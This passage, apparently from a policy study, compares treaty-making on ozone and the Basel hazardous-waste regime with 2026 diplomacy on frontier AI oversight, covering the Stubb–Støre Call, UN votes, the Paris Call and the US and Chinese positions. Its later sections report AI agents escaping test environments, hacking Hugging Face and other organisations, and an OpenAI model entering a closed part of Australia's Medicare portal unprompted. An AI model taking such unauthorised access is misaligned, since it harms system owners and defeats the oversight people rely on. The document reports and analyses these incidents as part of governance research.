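Governments had to deal with unusually few companies. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers, most of which could hope to profit from substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that the problem suited a mainly technological solution, which gave these companies a central role. French potash miners and British coal miners had no comparable substitute to sell.

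Most customers could also afford the change. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, so even a much more expensive substitute added little to the product's price. Some substitutes saved money. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the price of hydrocarbons for spray cans at $0.65 a kilogram, compared with $2.25 for CFCs. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to avoid cleaning them at all, before DuPont could offer them a replacement.

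The United States and Europe later switched roles on climate change. European governments wanted limits on greenhouse gases, and the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein attributes the American reversal mainly to costs and benefits, since prominent studies suggested the United States would lose from Kyoto. American companies also opposed it strongly. This switch makes it unlikely that the United States supported the ozone treaty because it was generally more committed to the environment than Europe.

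The harm to Americans gave their government a strong reason to act. Europeans faced the same kind of danger, but Britain and France resisted, and Britain supported a full phase-out only after ICI saw that it could profit from one. A government may therefore resist a rule that would protect its own people if the companies it listens to expect to lose from it, especially when the public is not yet worried.

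## Exporters and importers of hazardous waste under the Basel Convention

Toxic waste crosses a border because someone ships it and someone on the other side takes delivery. Norway could not keep out air pollution from Britain, but a country can keep out foreign waste by forbidding ships to unload it. The waste's producers then have to find somewhere else for it. A ban works only if customs officers know what is in the drums. In the late 1980s many poorer countries had no reliable way of finding out, so they asked the exporting countries to stop the waste before it left.

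### The drums at Koko

Disposal became expensive in rich countries as governments tightened environmental laws and residents fought new dumps near their homes. *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (Krueger, 1996) puts the price in the late 1980s at $100–2,000 a ton in industrialised countries and $2.50–50 a ton in Africa. A company disposing of 4,000 tons would have paid at least $400,000 at home and at most $200,000 in Africa, before shipping.

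In 1987 an Italian businessman began sending chemical waste, labelled as material for the building trade, to Koko, a small port in the Niger Delta. A farmer stored the drums in his yard, where they leaked into the soil and groundwater and made several villagers seriously ill. The Environment & Society Portal gives the number of drums as more than 2,000, while *A Chronology of the Basel Ban*, by Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the waste trade, gives 8,000. According to Ladapo (2013), in *The Contribution of Cartoonists to Environmental Debates in Nigeria*, Nigerian students in Pisa saw reports in the Italian press and wrote to news agencies at home about the scheme, which Nigerian inspectors had not discovered.

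Nigeria recalled its ambassador and seized an Italian freighter to make Italy take back the drums of waste. Italy sent two ships to collect the drums, then struggled to find ports that would let the ships in. The return of the waste gave Italian voters a reason to care about it. In Manfredonia, which a chemical company had already polluted for years, residents closed schools and businesses for more than a month to keep one ship out. It finally docked at Taranto in April 1989. By then Italy had also ordered companies to keep records of the waste they produced.

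Koko was one of several such cases. The *Khian Sea* left Philadelphia in 1986 with 14,000 tons of incinerator ash, dumped some on a Haitian beach and then spent more than two years looking for a port that would take the rest. Basel Action Network suspects that the crew dumped the rest in the Indian Ocean. Other countries were willing to take waste. Guinea-Bissau agreed to accept 15 million tons for $600 million, or $40 a ton, and a minister explained, "We need money." The government cancelled the deal under pressure from other African countries and campaigners.

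### The 1989 negotiations

UNEP had called in June 1987 for talks on a treaty, and Koko made them much more contentious. In May 1988 the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, called waste dumping a crime against Africa. African governments wanted a worldwide ban on trade in hazardous waste, and Greenpeace supported them.

Industrialised countries wanted to manage the trade rather than ban it. They argued that a ban would cost poor countries foreign currency and interrupt a business in recyclable materials that the OECD valued at $16 billion in 1989. At least 80 per cent of traded hazardous waste moved between industrialised countries, so a worldwide ban would have cost them far more than giving up exports to Africa. UNEP also opposed a complete ban, because some countries could dispose of a particular waste more safely than the country that produced it.

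The exporters initially preferred simple notification, under which they would tell the importing country about a shipment and then send it without waiting for a reply. The compromise was prior informed consent, which gives the importing country the right to refuse each shipment. The OECD and the European Community had already adopted similar rules, so the exporters gave up less than they seemed to. Krueger notes that they had the stronger bargaining position, because the existing trade would continue without a treaty.

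The conference adopted the Basel Convention unanimously on 22 March 1989. But according to *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* by Kummer Peiry, who was the convention's executive secretary when she wrote it, the African states declined to sign at the ceremony because they thought the treaty too weak, while the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan held back because they thought it too strong. Supporters of a ban did win one useful concession, suggested by Greenpeace, which required the treaty's members to reconsider a ban at regular intervals.

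### How prior informed consent works

Each member names an authority, usually an office in its environment or foreign ministry, to handle the paperwork. A shipment then goes through these steps:

1. The exporting country notifies the importing country, and any country the waste will pass through, in writing. The notice describes the waste, the reason for exporting it and the method of disposal.
2. The importing country consents, refuses or asks for more information. A transit country that is a member can also refuse, unless it has waived its right to give written consent.
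3. The importing country confirms that the exporter and the disposal company have a contract for environmentally sound treatment.
4. The exporting country allows the waste to leave only after it has received the written consent and this confirmation.
5. A document describing the waste travels with it, and the exporter receives confirmation when disposal is complete.

A shipment that breaks these rules is illegal. If the exporter is at fault, its country may have to take the waste back, as Italy did. If the importing side is at fault, the importing country must arrange safe disposal.

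The procedure depends on the importing authority being able to judge the notice. Krueger describes an American official who tried to trace notices sent to Africa under a similar system for toxic chemicals. The authorities there either did not have the notices or could not work out what to do about them. The exporting country has to check only that a disposal contract exists, not review its terms. Developing countries wanted the treaty's secretariat to receive a copy of every notice and reply, but the United States and other industrialised countries objected that this would waste the secretariat's resources. As a result, no one outside the countries concerned could routinely check whether consent was genuine.

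### Import bans and the Bamako Convention

Under the Basel Convention, members may not export hazardous waste to a member that has banned its import, so a national import ban also obliges exporting members to block such shipments. Three countries had import bans in 1986, 33 in 1988 and more than 100 by 1994.

Importers also made agreements as groups. Sixty-nine African, Caribbean and Pacific countries agreed not to import hazardous waste in a trade and aid treaty with the European Community in December 1989, and the Community agreed not to send it to them. In January 1991, twelve African states signed the Bamako Convention, which took effect in 1998 and prohibits all imports of hazardous and radioactive waste into Africa. A regional ban addresses the problem that Guinea-Bissau raised, because a trader needs only one willing government to get waste into a region.

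Each new ban made the remaining countries more attractive to waste traders. After the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, Western waste, much of it German, went to Poland, Romania and other formerly communist countries that were slower to close their borders, which made these countries new allies of the African states.

### The 1994 decision

At the convention's first conference, in 1992, the Group of 77, a bloc that includes most developing countries, proposed banning all hazardous waste exports from OECD countries to countries outside the OECD. Denmark broke with the rest of the European Community and supported the ban, but the conference only made requests of its members.

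*A Victory for Environment and Justice* (Puckett and Fogel, 1994) describes the convention's second conference, held in Geneva in March 1994. Its main opponents in that account are Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, which it calls the "Sinister Seven". Puckett and Fogel worked for Greenpeace, so, given that language, their judgements of motive need caution.

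The European Union offered to stop exports for final disposal but not for recycling, and proposed a list of developing countries willing to accept particular wastes. The Group of 77 refused to discuss any exceptions and said it would call a vote if necessary. China and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe joined the group, giving it the two-thirds majority it needed to win a vote. The exporters therefore benefited less from the usual preference for consensus.

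The European position then collapsed within two days. The Dutch government decided it could not defend its opposition at home. Italy, which had sent the drums to Koko, proposed a strong text that let the others change sides without adopting Denmark's. Germany followed when it saw it would lose the vote among EU members, and Britain agreed last. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States could then only bargain over the wording and the date. On 25 March the conference agreed by consensus to ban exports for final disposal immediately and exports for recycling after the end of 1997.

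The importers won without paying anyone or threatening trade sanctions, although the reward-and-sanction model suggests that weak victims have to pay. One reason is that Europe had little of the trade left to lose. The EU had already decided to end most exports for disposal, and more than 100 countries had banned imports. Greenpeace's records, which certainly miss some shipments, show that 2.5 million tons went from OECD to non-OECD countries between 1989 and early 1994, well under 1 per cent of the hazardous waste OECD countries produced in that time. A delegate from El Salvador asked why the exporters found it so hard to give up such a small trade.

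### Would a ban end legitimate recycling?

The exporters' strongest argument against a ban was recycling. In September 1995 the conference adopted its decision as a treaty amendment, the Ban Amendment, despite efforts by Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and others to undo the decision. Industry groups called the ban inefficient, contrary to free trade and patronising to developing countries. India and Brazil also worried about the cost. *Trashing Free Trade*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, argues that such controls cut poor countries off from materials they need for growth, and that this growth would pay for environmental protection.

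Campaigners replied that traders were using recycling as a cover. By Greenpeace's count, the share of proposed shipments described as recycling or further use rose from 30 per cent in 1980–88 to 90 per cent in 1993. Some of these materials were valuable, but recovering them could be dangerous. In 1992 three workers at a South African plant that imported mercury waste suffered mercury poisoning, and one died.

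Yang's *Trade for the Environment* (2020) makes a more careful case for regulated trade. She shows that newly industrialising countries import waste containing lead, copper and other metals to supply their factories. The ban sorts countries by membership of the OECD or the EU, so it treats a country with a modern smelter the same as one with no treatment plant. It also doesn't stop a newly industrialising country from sending waste to a poorer one. She would encourage capable countries to import waste and help weaker ones to control it.

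Her criticism of the categories is fair, but a system that lets capable countries opt in would resemble the list the EU proposed in 1994. The Group of 77 had a practical reason to reject that list. Someone would have had to decide which countries were capable, and governments short of money would have had an incentive to claim they were. The group's chairman, Devanesan Nesiah of Sri Lanka, warned that any loophole would quickly widen.

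### Twenty-four years to enter into force

The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the members, but they disagreed about whether this meant current members or those that had voted in 1995. The first reading would have raised the target each time a country joined. In October 2011, Indonesia and Switzerland brokered a deal in which members settled on the second reading (Common Dreams, 2011). That reading required 66 ratifications, according to Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment*.

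Croatia's ratification in September 2019 was the last one needed, and the amendment took effect on 5 December. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries will* (2019) lists the large countries that had not ratified it: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Russia, India, Brazil and Mexico. EU law had applied the ban since 1998, so the amendment mostly confirmed what its strongest supporters among the exporters were already doing.

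### The United States outside the convention

The United States eventually signed the convention but has not ratified it. By February 1998 every other OECD country had joined. In principle this should have isolated American companies, because members may not trade hazardous waste with non-members.

Article 11 of the convention, however, lets members trade with a non-member under a separate agreement if its standards are no less environmentally sound than the convention's. The OECD has its own rules for waste that its members send each other for recovery, and the United States has bilateral agreements to import waste from Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines. Yang reports that the computer-chip maker Intel asked for the Costa Rican agreement before it opened factories there, so that it could ship waste back to North America. The United States therefore lost much less by staying outside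 the convention than it would have under the ozone treaty's trade ban.

The United States is not a member of the convention, but its exporters are still affected, because members must turn away their waste unless a separate agreement covers it. After a proposal by Norway, the members agreed in May 2019 to extend the controls to many kinds of plastic waste, starting in 2021. The United States could not vote on the change. Staub (2019), in *Basel changes may have ‘bigger impact’ than China ban*, expected it to create more uncertainty for American exports of scrap plastic.

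### What happened to the waste

The convention does not seem to have reduced the trade as a whole. Kellenberg and Levinson (2014), in *Waste of Effort?*, compared annual shipments between pairs of countries before and after one of them joined, and found almost no evidence of a reduction. Yang calculates from members' reports that imports rose from 2.95 million tons in 1998 to 11.8 million in 2011 for industrialised countries, and from 1.09 million to 1.84 million for newly industrialising countries.

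These totals are a poor measure of what the African states wanted. About 87 per cent of the reported trade is between industrialised countries, which the ban allows. Yang finds no evidence that most hazardous waste crosses borders to be dumped in poorer countries. But her data come from governments, and most of the least developed countries cannot inspect what crosses their borders. Nobody has a reliable count of illegal shipments.

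Krueger analysed Greenpeace's records of proposed waste deals. From 1970 to 1990, developing countries rejected 78 of 103 proposals. From 1989 to 1993, countries outside the OECD rejected only 135 of 667, while 278 went ahead. Exporting countries stopped or took back another 75. The lower refusal rate does not prove that consent had failed, because the second group of countries includes Eastern Europe and more of the proposals were for recycling. Traders may also have stopped asking countries with import bans. Still, the 278 completed deals show that many importers either wanted the waste or did not stop it.

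Exporters could still easily get waste past customs by labelling it falsely. In 1992 an American company sold Bangladesh more than 3,000 tons of fertiliser contaminated with lead and cadmium, and farmers spread it on their fields. In 2006 a ship from Amsterdam unloaded toxic waste at Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire, a party to the Bamako Convention. A local contractor disposed of it improperly, and by Yang's figures 17 people died and more than 30,000 were injured. The Basel Convention's members had adopted a protocol on compensation for such damage in 1999, but it was still not in force in 2010.

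In other cases the importing country's own businesses wanted the trade, and a government may support a ban at a conference while still letting its recyclers import waste. Costa Rica belongs to a Central American agreement that bans hazardous waste imports, yet it reported importing 21,584 tons in 2017, mainly metal waste for recovery. Nigeria ratified the Ban Amendment in 2004 and has imported small amounts from the United States and Belgium since 2012.

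China showed how much pressure a large importer can put on exporters by refusing their waste. In 2017 it banned 24 kinds of solid waste, most of it not hazardous. It had been the world's largest importer of recyclable waste, and unsold material soon piled up in North America, Europe and Australia. Yang argues that this forced exporting countries to develop policies to produce less waste. China did not need a treaty because it had a huge market and could enforce its rules. Australia, which is planning rules for foreign AI developers, has a much smaller market to close. China's ban also sent waste dealers to other Asian countries, and Thailand, India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam then introduced their own restrictions.

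## The 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the states that did not sign

A port can turn away a ship full of waste, but people use foreign AI models over the internet. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also enter a computer in another country without anyone there agreeing. Governments that want more protection than their own laws provide have to ask the developers, or the few states with legal authority over them. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal to those developers and states about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States and China, which lead in developing these models, did not sign.

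### What the Call asks for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives examples. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests.

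The leaders make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they release a model. Independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
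- UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies. A company can require its own staff to run tests, but only a government can require every company to run them, and the leaders do not ask governments to do so.

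The third request, which concerns verification, is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. Verification means that outsiders check whether developers follow the rules. Suppose states agreed that no company should release a model able to break into a bank's computers on its own, unless the model had certain safeguards. Someone would have to test each new model for that ability and then inspect the safeguards. Both steps would require access to the company, which its host state could forbid.

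Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors can enter nuclear plants because governments have agreed to it. The Call asks UN members only to explore creating an institution, so any agreement on inspections would have to come later.

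### No deadline and no pause

In 1983 Norway and Finland, together with Sweden, asked other countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent within ten years. Their 2026 request contained no numbers or dates. The Call is not binding and creates no UN agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also does not specify which capabilities would lead the institution to convene states.

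The Call also does not ask anyone to stop or slow down, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development earlier that month. Støre came closest to asking for a slowdown when he said the most advanced models must be developed at a pace that lets people keep control of them. Stubb said the choice was to compete, cooperate or withdraw, and he preferred to cooperate.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thought the leaders had chosen the wrong remedy. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said governments were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the European Union and the US government could already enforce European AI law and the laws against hacking. He thought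 prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

Earlier treaties support his point about delay. The Watercourses Convention took seventeen years to enter into force, and the ban on exporting hazardous waste took twenty-four. But half of his alternative depends on the US government, and a victim state cannot make American prosecutors bring a case any more than it can make Congress pass a law. Enforcing European law avoids this problem but mainly protects Europeans.

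Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, defended the Call more modestly. When a broadcaster asked what an appeal would change, he conceded that the question was fair and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled frontier research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

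### Who signed

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at its launch. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

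Norway, Canada and the Netherlands had spent years asking their neighbours to reduce sulphur or salt pollution. Turkey, which opposed the Watercourses Convention as an upstream state, is now asking for rules on a technology developed mostly elsewhere. Australia has experienced the problem directly, because an OpenAI agent entered the online portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country wanted the benefits of AI, but that safeguards would require international cooperation because the risks crossed borders.

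The signatories of the Call gave up very little, unlike the ten countries that formed the 30 per cent club in 1984, each of which promised to cut its own emissions. Some signatories of the Call do have AI companies, such as Cohere in Canada, but the most capable models come from elsewhere, so companies outside these countries would bear the main costs of testing and inspection. This may have made it easier to collect signatures, but the signatures are therefore not evidence of what these governments would do if their own industries had to bear the costs.

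None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) was on the first list of signatories. Elbalad News notes that the published text does not explain why the United States and China were missing. Absence from a list is weaker evidence of opposition than a vote against a resolution, because a government may not have been asked to sign or may not have decided in time.

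The Call remained open to other leaders. One later report lists France as a signatory, but France is not on the Finnish presidency's launch list. In November France hosted a declaration that cited the Call as groundwork, but that passage does not state whether France had endorsed it. The French government clearly favoured international rules, whatever the reason for its absence from the list in September.

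In one sense the absent states did not block anything. There was no conference at which they could have prevented the Call's adoption, and there is no evidence that they weakened the text. The Call would not have bound them even if they had signed. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its request to explore creating an institution. But only governments can give such an institution authority over developers.

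### The United States and the UN, 2024–2026

The United States had previously supported UN statements about AI. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and which China co-sponsored. That July it supported a Chinese resolution urging rich countries to help poorer ones get access to the technology (Associated Press, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, 2024). Both resolutions were recommendations, so neither obliged the United States to regulate its companies.

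The American position had changed by February 2025, the month after Donald Trump returned to office. At an AI summit hosted by France in Paris, 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a final statement calling for more international cooperation and coordinated governance of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Katz (2025), in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*, reports that Vice President JD Vance gave a speech before the statement came out, attacking European regulation and criticising foreign governments thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. A British spokesman said only that Britain could not agree to every part of the statement.

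Both countries therefore did not join a text that other governments adopted. In his speech, Vance also complained about laws that foreign governments might pass on their own, but that complaint did not yet amount to a penalty.

Later in 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and publishes an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies and researchers. Guterres said at a meeting about the dialogue in New York that September that AI was already transforming the world (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

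The Assembly still had to appoint the panel's forty members. Guterres recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates, and they included two Americans and two Chinese experts. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, as Turkey had done over the Watercourses Convention in 1997. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The United States and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to a Russian member. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

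The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the UN had neither the authority nor the expertise for such a panel. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she complained that the members had not been selected transparently. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also promised support for "like-minded nations" that wanted to encourage AI development. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote.

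The United States failed to prevent adoption because the Assembly decided by majority and almost no other state voted with the United States. It had little to lose, since the panel can summarise research on what AI systems do but cannot order a company to test or withdraw one. A majority could probably create a larger institution in the same way, but its vote would not give the institution's inspectors the right to enter a laboratory in California.

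The dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Guterres called for a global system of governance. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

### The Security Council debate

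Two days after the Call, France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, held a debate on AI and international security. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made requests similar to the Call's. He asked for common testing standards, verification systems and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

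Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected new international controls. He said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", and warned against letting international dialogue move toward such structures. He quoted Trump, who had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. Kratsios also said the administration had acted to keep frontier AI advancing safely (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He wanted each government to develop its own expertise, and international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice.

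Kratsios and Lovelace objected to international authority over AI. Their objection is closer to Turkey and China's position on rivers in 1997, when both appealed to sovereignty, than to Britain's early argument about acid rain. British officials doubted that their sulphur was killing Norwegian fish, so new evidence could weaken their case. A better scientific report from the UN panel would not answer Kratsios and Lovelace's objection.

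Kratsios's speech was the clearest American warning that the United States would try to prevent the adoption of a global rule. The Security Council had no resolution before it that day, but as a permanent member the United States could veto one by itself.

Other permanent members disagreed with Kratsios to different degrees. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, asked countries to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for AI governance. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that its developers are transparent. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted human control over AI but thought each state should choose its own controls, according to Xinhua (2026). These speeches are another reason not to treat the states that did not sign the Call as a single bloc.

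### Access to the models and the G7

Countries that import AI want protection from its dangers, but they also want to use it. The Call reflects both aims, since its signatories ask for oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI.

This conflict had come up in June, when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France. A week earlier, the Trump administration had stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad that American officials recognised the danger, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek. He asked the group to work together on regulation. Altman similarly asked for an international forum where countries could agree on guardrails.

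Officials also discussed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced models, which they could use to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said he hoped for close coordination with the US government because the technology's potential should be available to all countries (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)).

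Such a partnership would share the models rather than restrict how companies develop them, so it gave the United States no rule to block. But the United States could offer or withhold that access in a later negotiation. Britain had no comparable leverage over Norway, because its sulphur emissions were of no use to Norwegians. A country that depends on American models for its cyber defence may be reluctant to lead a campaign for rules that Washington opposes. Merz nevertheless signed the Call three months later.

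### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. Six governments signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September appeal, but the other fifteen of that appeal's twenty countries did not sign the Paris Call.

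This declaration differed from the September one mainly in that companies signed it too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Governments, researchers and developers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. Developers also promised ways to shut down their models when necessary.

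The signatories committed to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Those authorities would oversee compliance, and independent evaluators would check it. For a company in California, the competent authority is presumably American, so the text leaves the host state in charge of the standards, much as Kratsios had asked.

The published versions differ on verification, which matters for any future institution. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian version has the same list without verification.

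Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), Google, Meta and China did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration set no shared limits on risk, no timetable and no penalty for breaking a promise.

The United States stayed outside the Paris Call, but American companies still made commitments to foreign governments. This is an advantage over a treaty, which reaches a company only through its host state. In the Rhine dispute, Dutch growers also bypassed the French government, but they had a court that could order the mines to pay. The countries behind the Paris Call have only promises, and only from the companies that signed.

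Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also joined the discussion but were not among the six (Arab48, 2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on assessing risk and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. He also planned to make AI a leading priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

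The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the main host states. But G20 leaders adopt statements by consensus, so either country could block one or demand weaker wording. At the time of the Paris meeting, Britain's plan was still a proposal for the following year, and there was no G20 text.

### American cooperation outside the UN

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department said that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI [superintelligence] era alone". Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) says the signatories will set up working groups on subjects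 including security, innovation policy and AI adoption.

The US government therefore accepts international cooperation on AI when it chooses the partners and the subject. The declaration covers supplies of sensitive technology, energy and logistics. It does not address the Call's requests for independent evaluation or incident reports.

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and the declaration. An American official expected Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission, which had also signed the Call, to join the declaration the following week. These governments evidently saw no contradiction between asking for oversight of AI and joining an American-led supply chain group. But membership may give them more to lose if they later quarrel with Washington about rules for American companies.

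### Russia's resolution in the General Assembly

The next UN vote divided governments differently. On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the global dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-authored the draft, and Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news (2026), which cites the Russian news agency TASS.

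Only two countries had voted against the panel's members in February, so the 57 votes against Russia's draft probably came largely from governments that supported the panel but disliked something else in the text, or its sponsors. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western countries had especially resisted the passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolizing AI. He accused them of using "various tricks" to delay important decisions (CNews (2026)). This is one side's account, and it does not include how the United States voted.

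In the 1990 ozone negotiations, developing countries also asked for access to technology. At the UN in 2026, the group of countries that want access to AI only partly overlaps with the group that want its developers to accept inspections. A resolution written for the first group can lose the support of the second.

The committee approved the draft over the opponents' objections, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Even if it passed, the draft would not impose safety tests on any developer, and it had excluded military uses from the start.

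### China's position

China has been much more willing than the United States to support UN texts on AI. According to Vedomosti (2026), 140 countries backed China's July 2024 resolution. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised cooperation and access for developing countries, whereas Stubb and Støre want an institution that could also help verify whether developers follow safety standards.

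At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony through monopoly. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries, and he promoted open-source development. He also said technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. He wanted governments to set up a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency measures (CNews).

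If "consensus" means what it does at many treaty conferences, such a system would let China or the United States block any rule it disliked. Fu's speech therefore supports the idea of global governance without committing China to any particular limit on its own developers.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| American resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Sponsored it | Co-sponsored it |
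| Chinese resolution on access to AI, July 2024 | Supported it | Sponsored it |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not on the first list | Not on the first list |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Russian draft resolution, November 2026 | Vote not reported | Voted in favour |

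China blocked none of these texts, but it did not join either of the 2026 appeals for independent evaluation of frontier models. The texts it supported were less demanding of developers. The record does not show whether China objects to outside inspection, prefers to work through the UN, or did not want to join European initiatives it had not helped to write. Its response to a proposal to let foreign evaluators test Chinese models would reveal more about its position than another General Assembly vote. The United States and China had meanwhile agreed to hold talks on AI without the countries that signed the Call.

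## Australia after an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal

Three days after Australia joined the Call, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. His government had known about the break-in for two weeks. It complained to the company, ordered a review and in November promised its own law. None of the leading developers is Australian, so the episode is an early test of how much a country can do about foreign AI without the host state's help.

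### What the agent did and how Australia found out

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figures and got into a part of the Medicare portal that was closed to the public, though nobody had told it to break in.

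The harm seems to have been small. Australian officials said the portal held only aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle individual claims. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026)).

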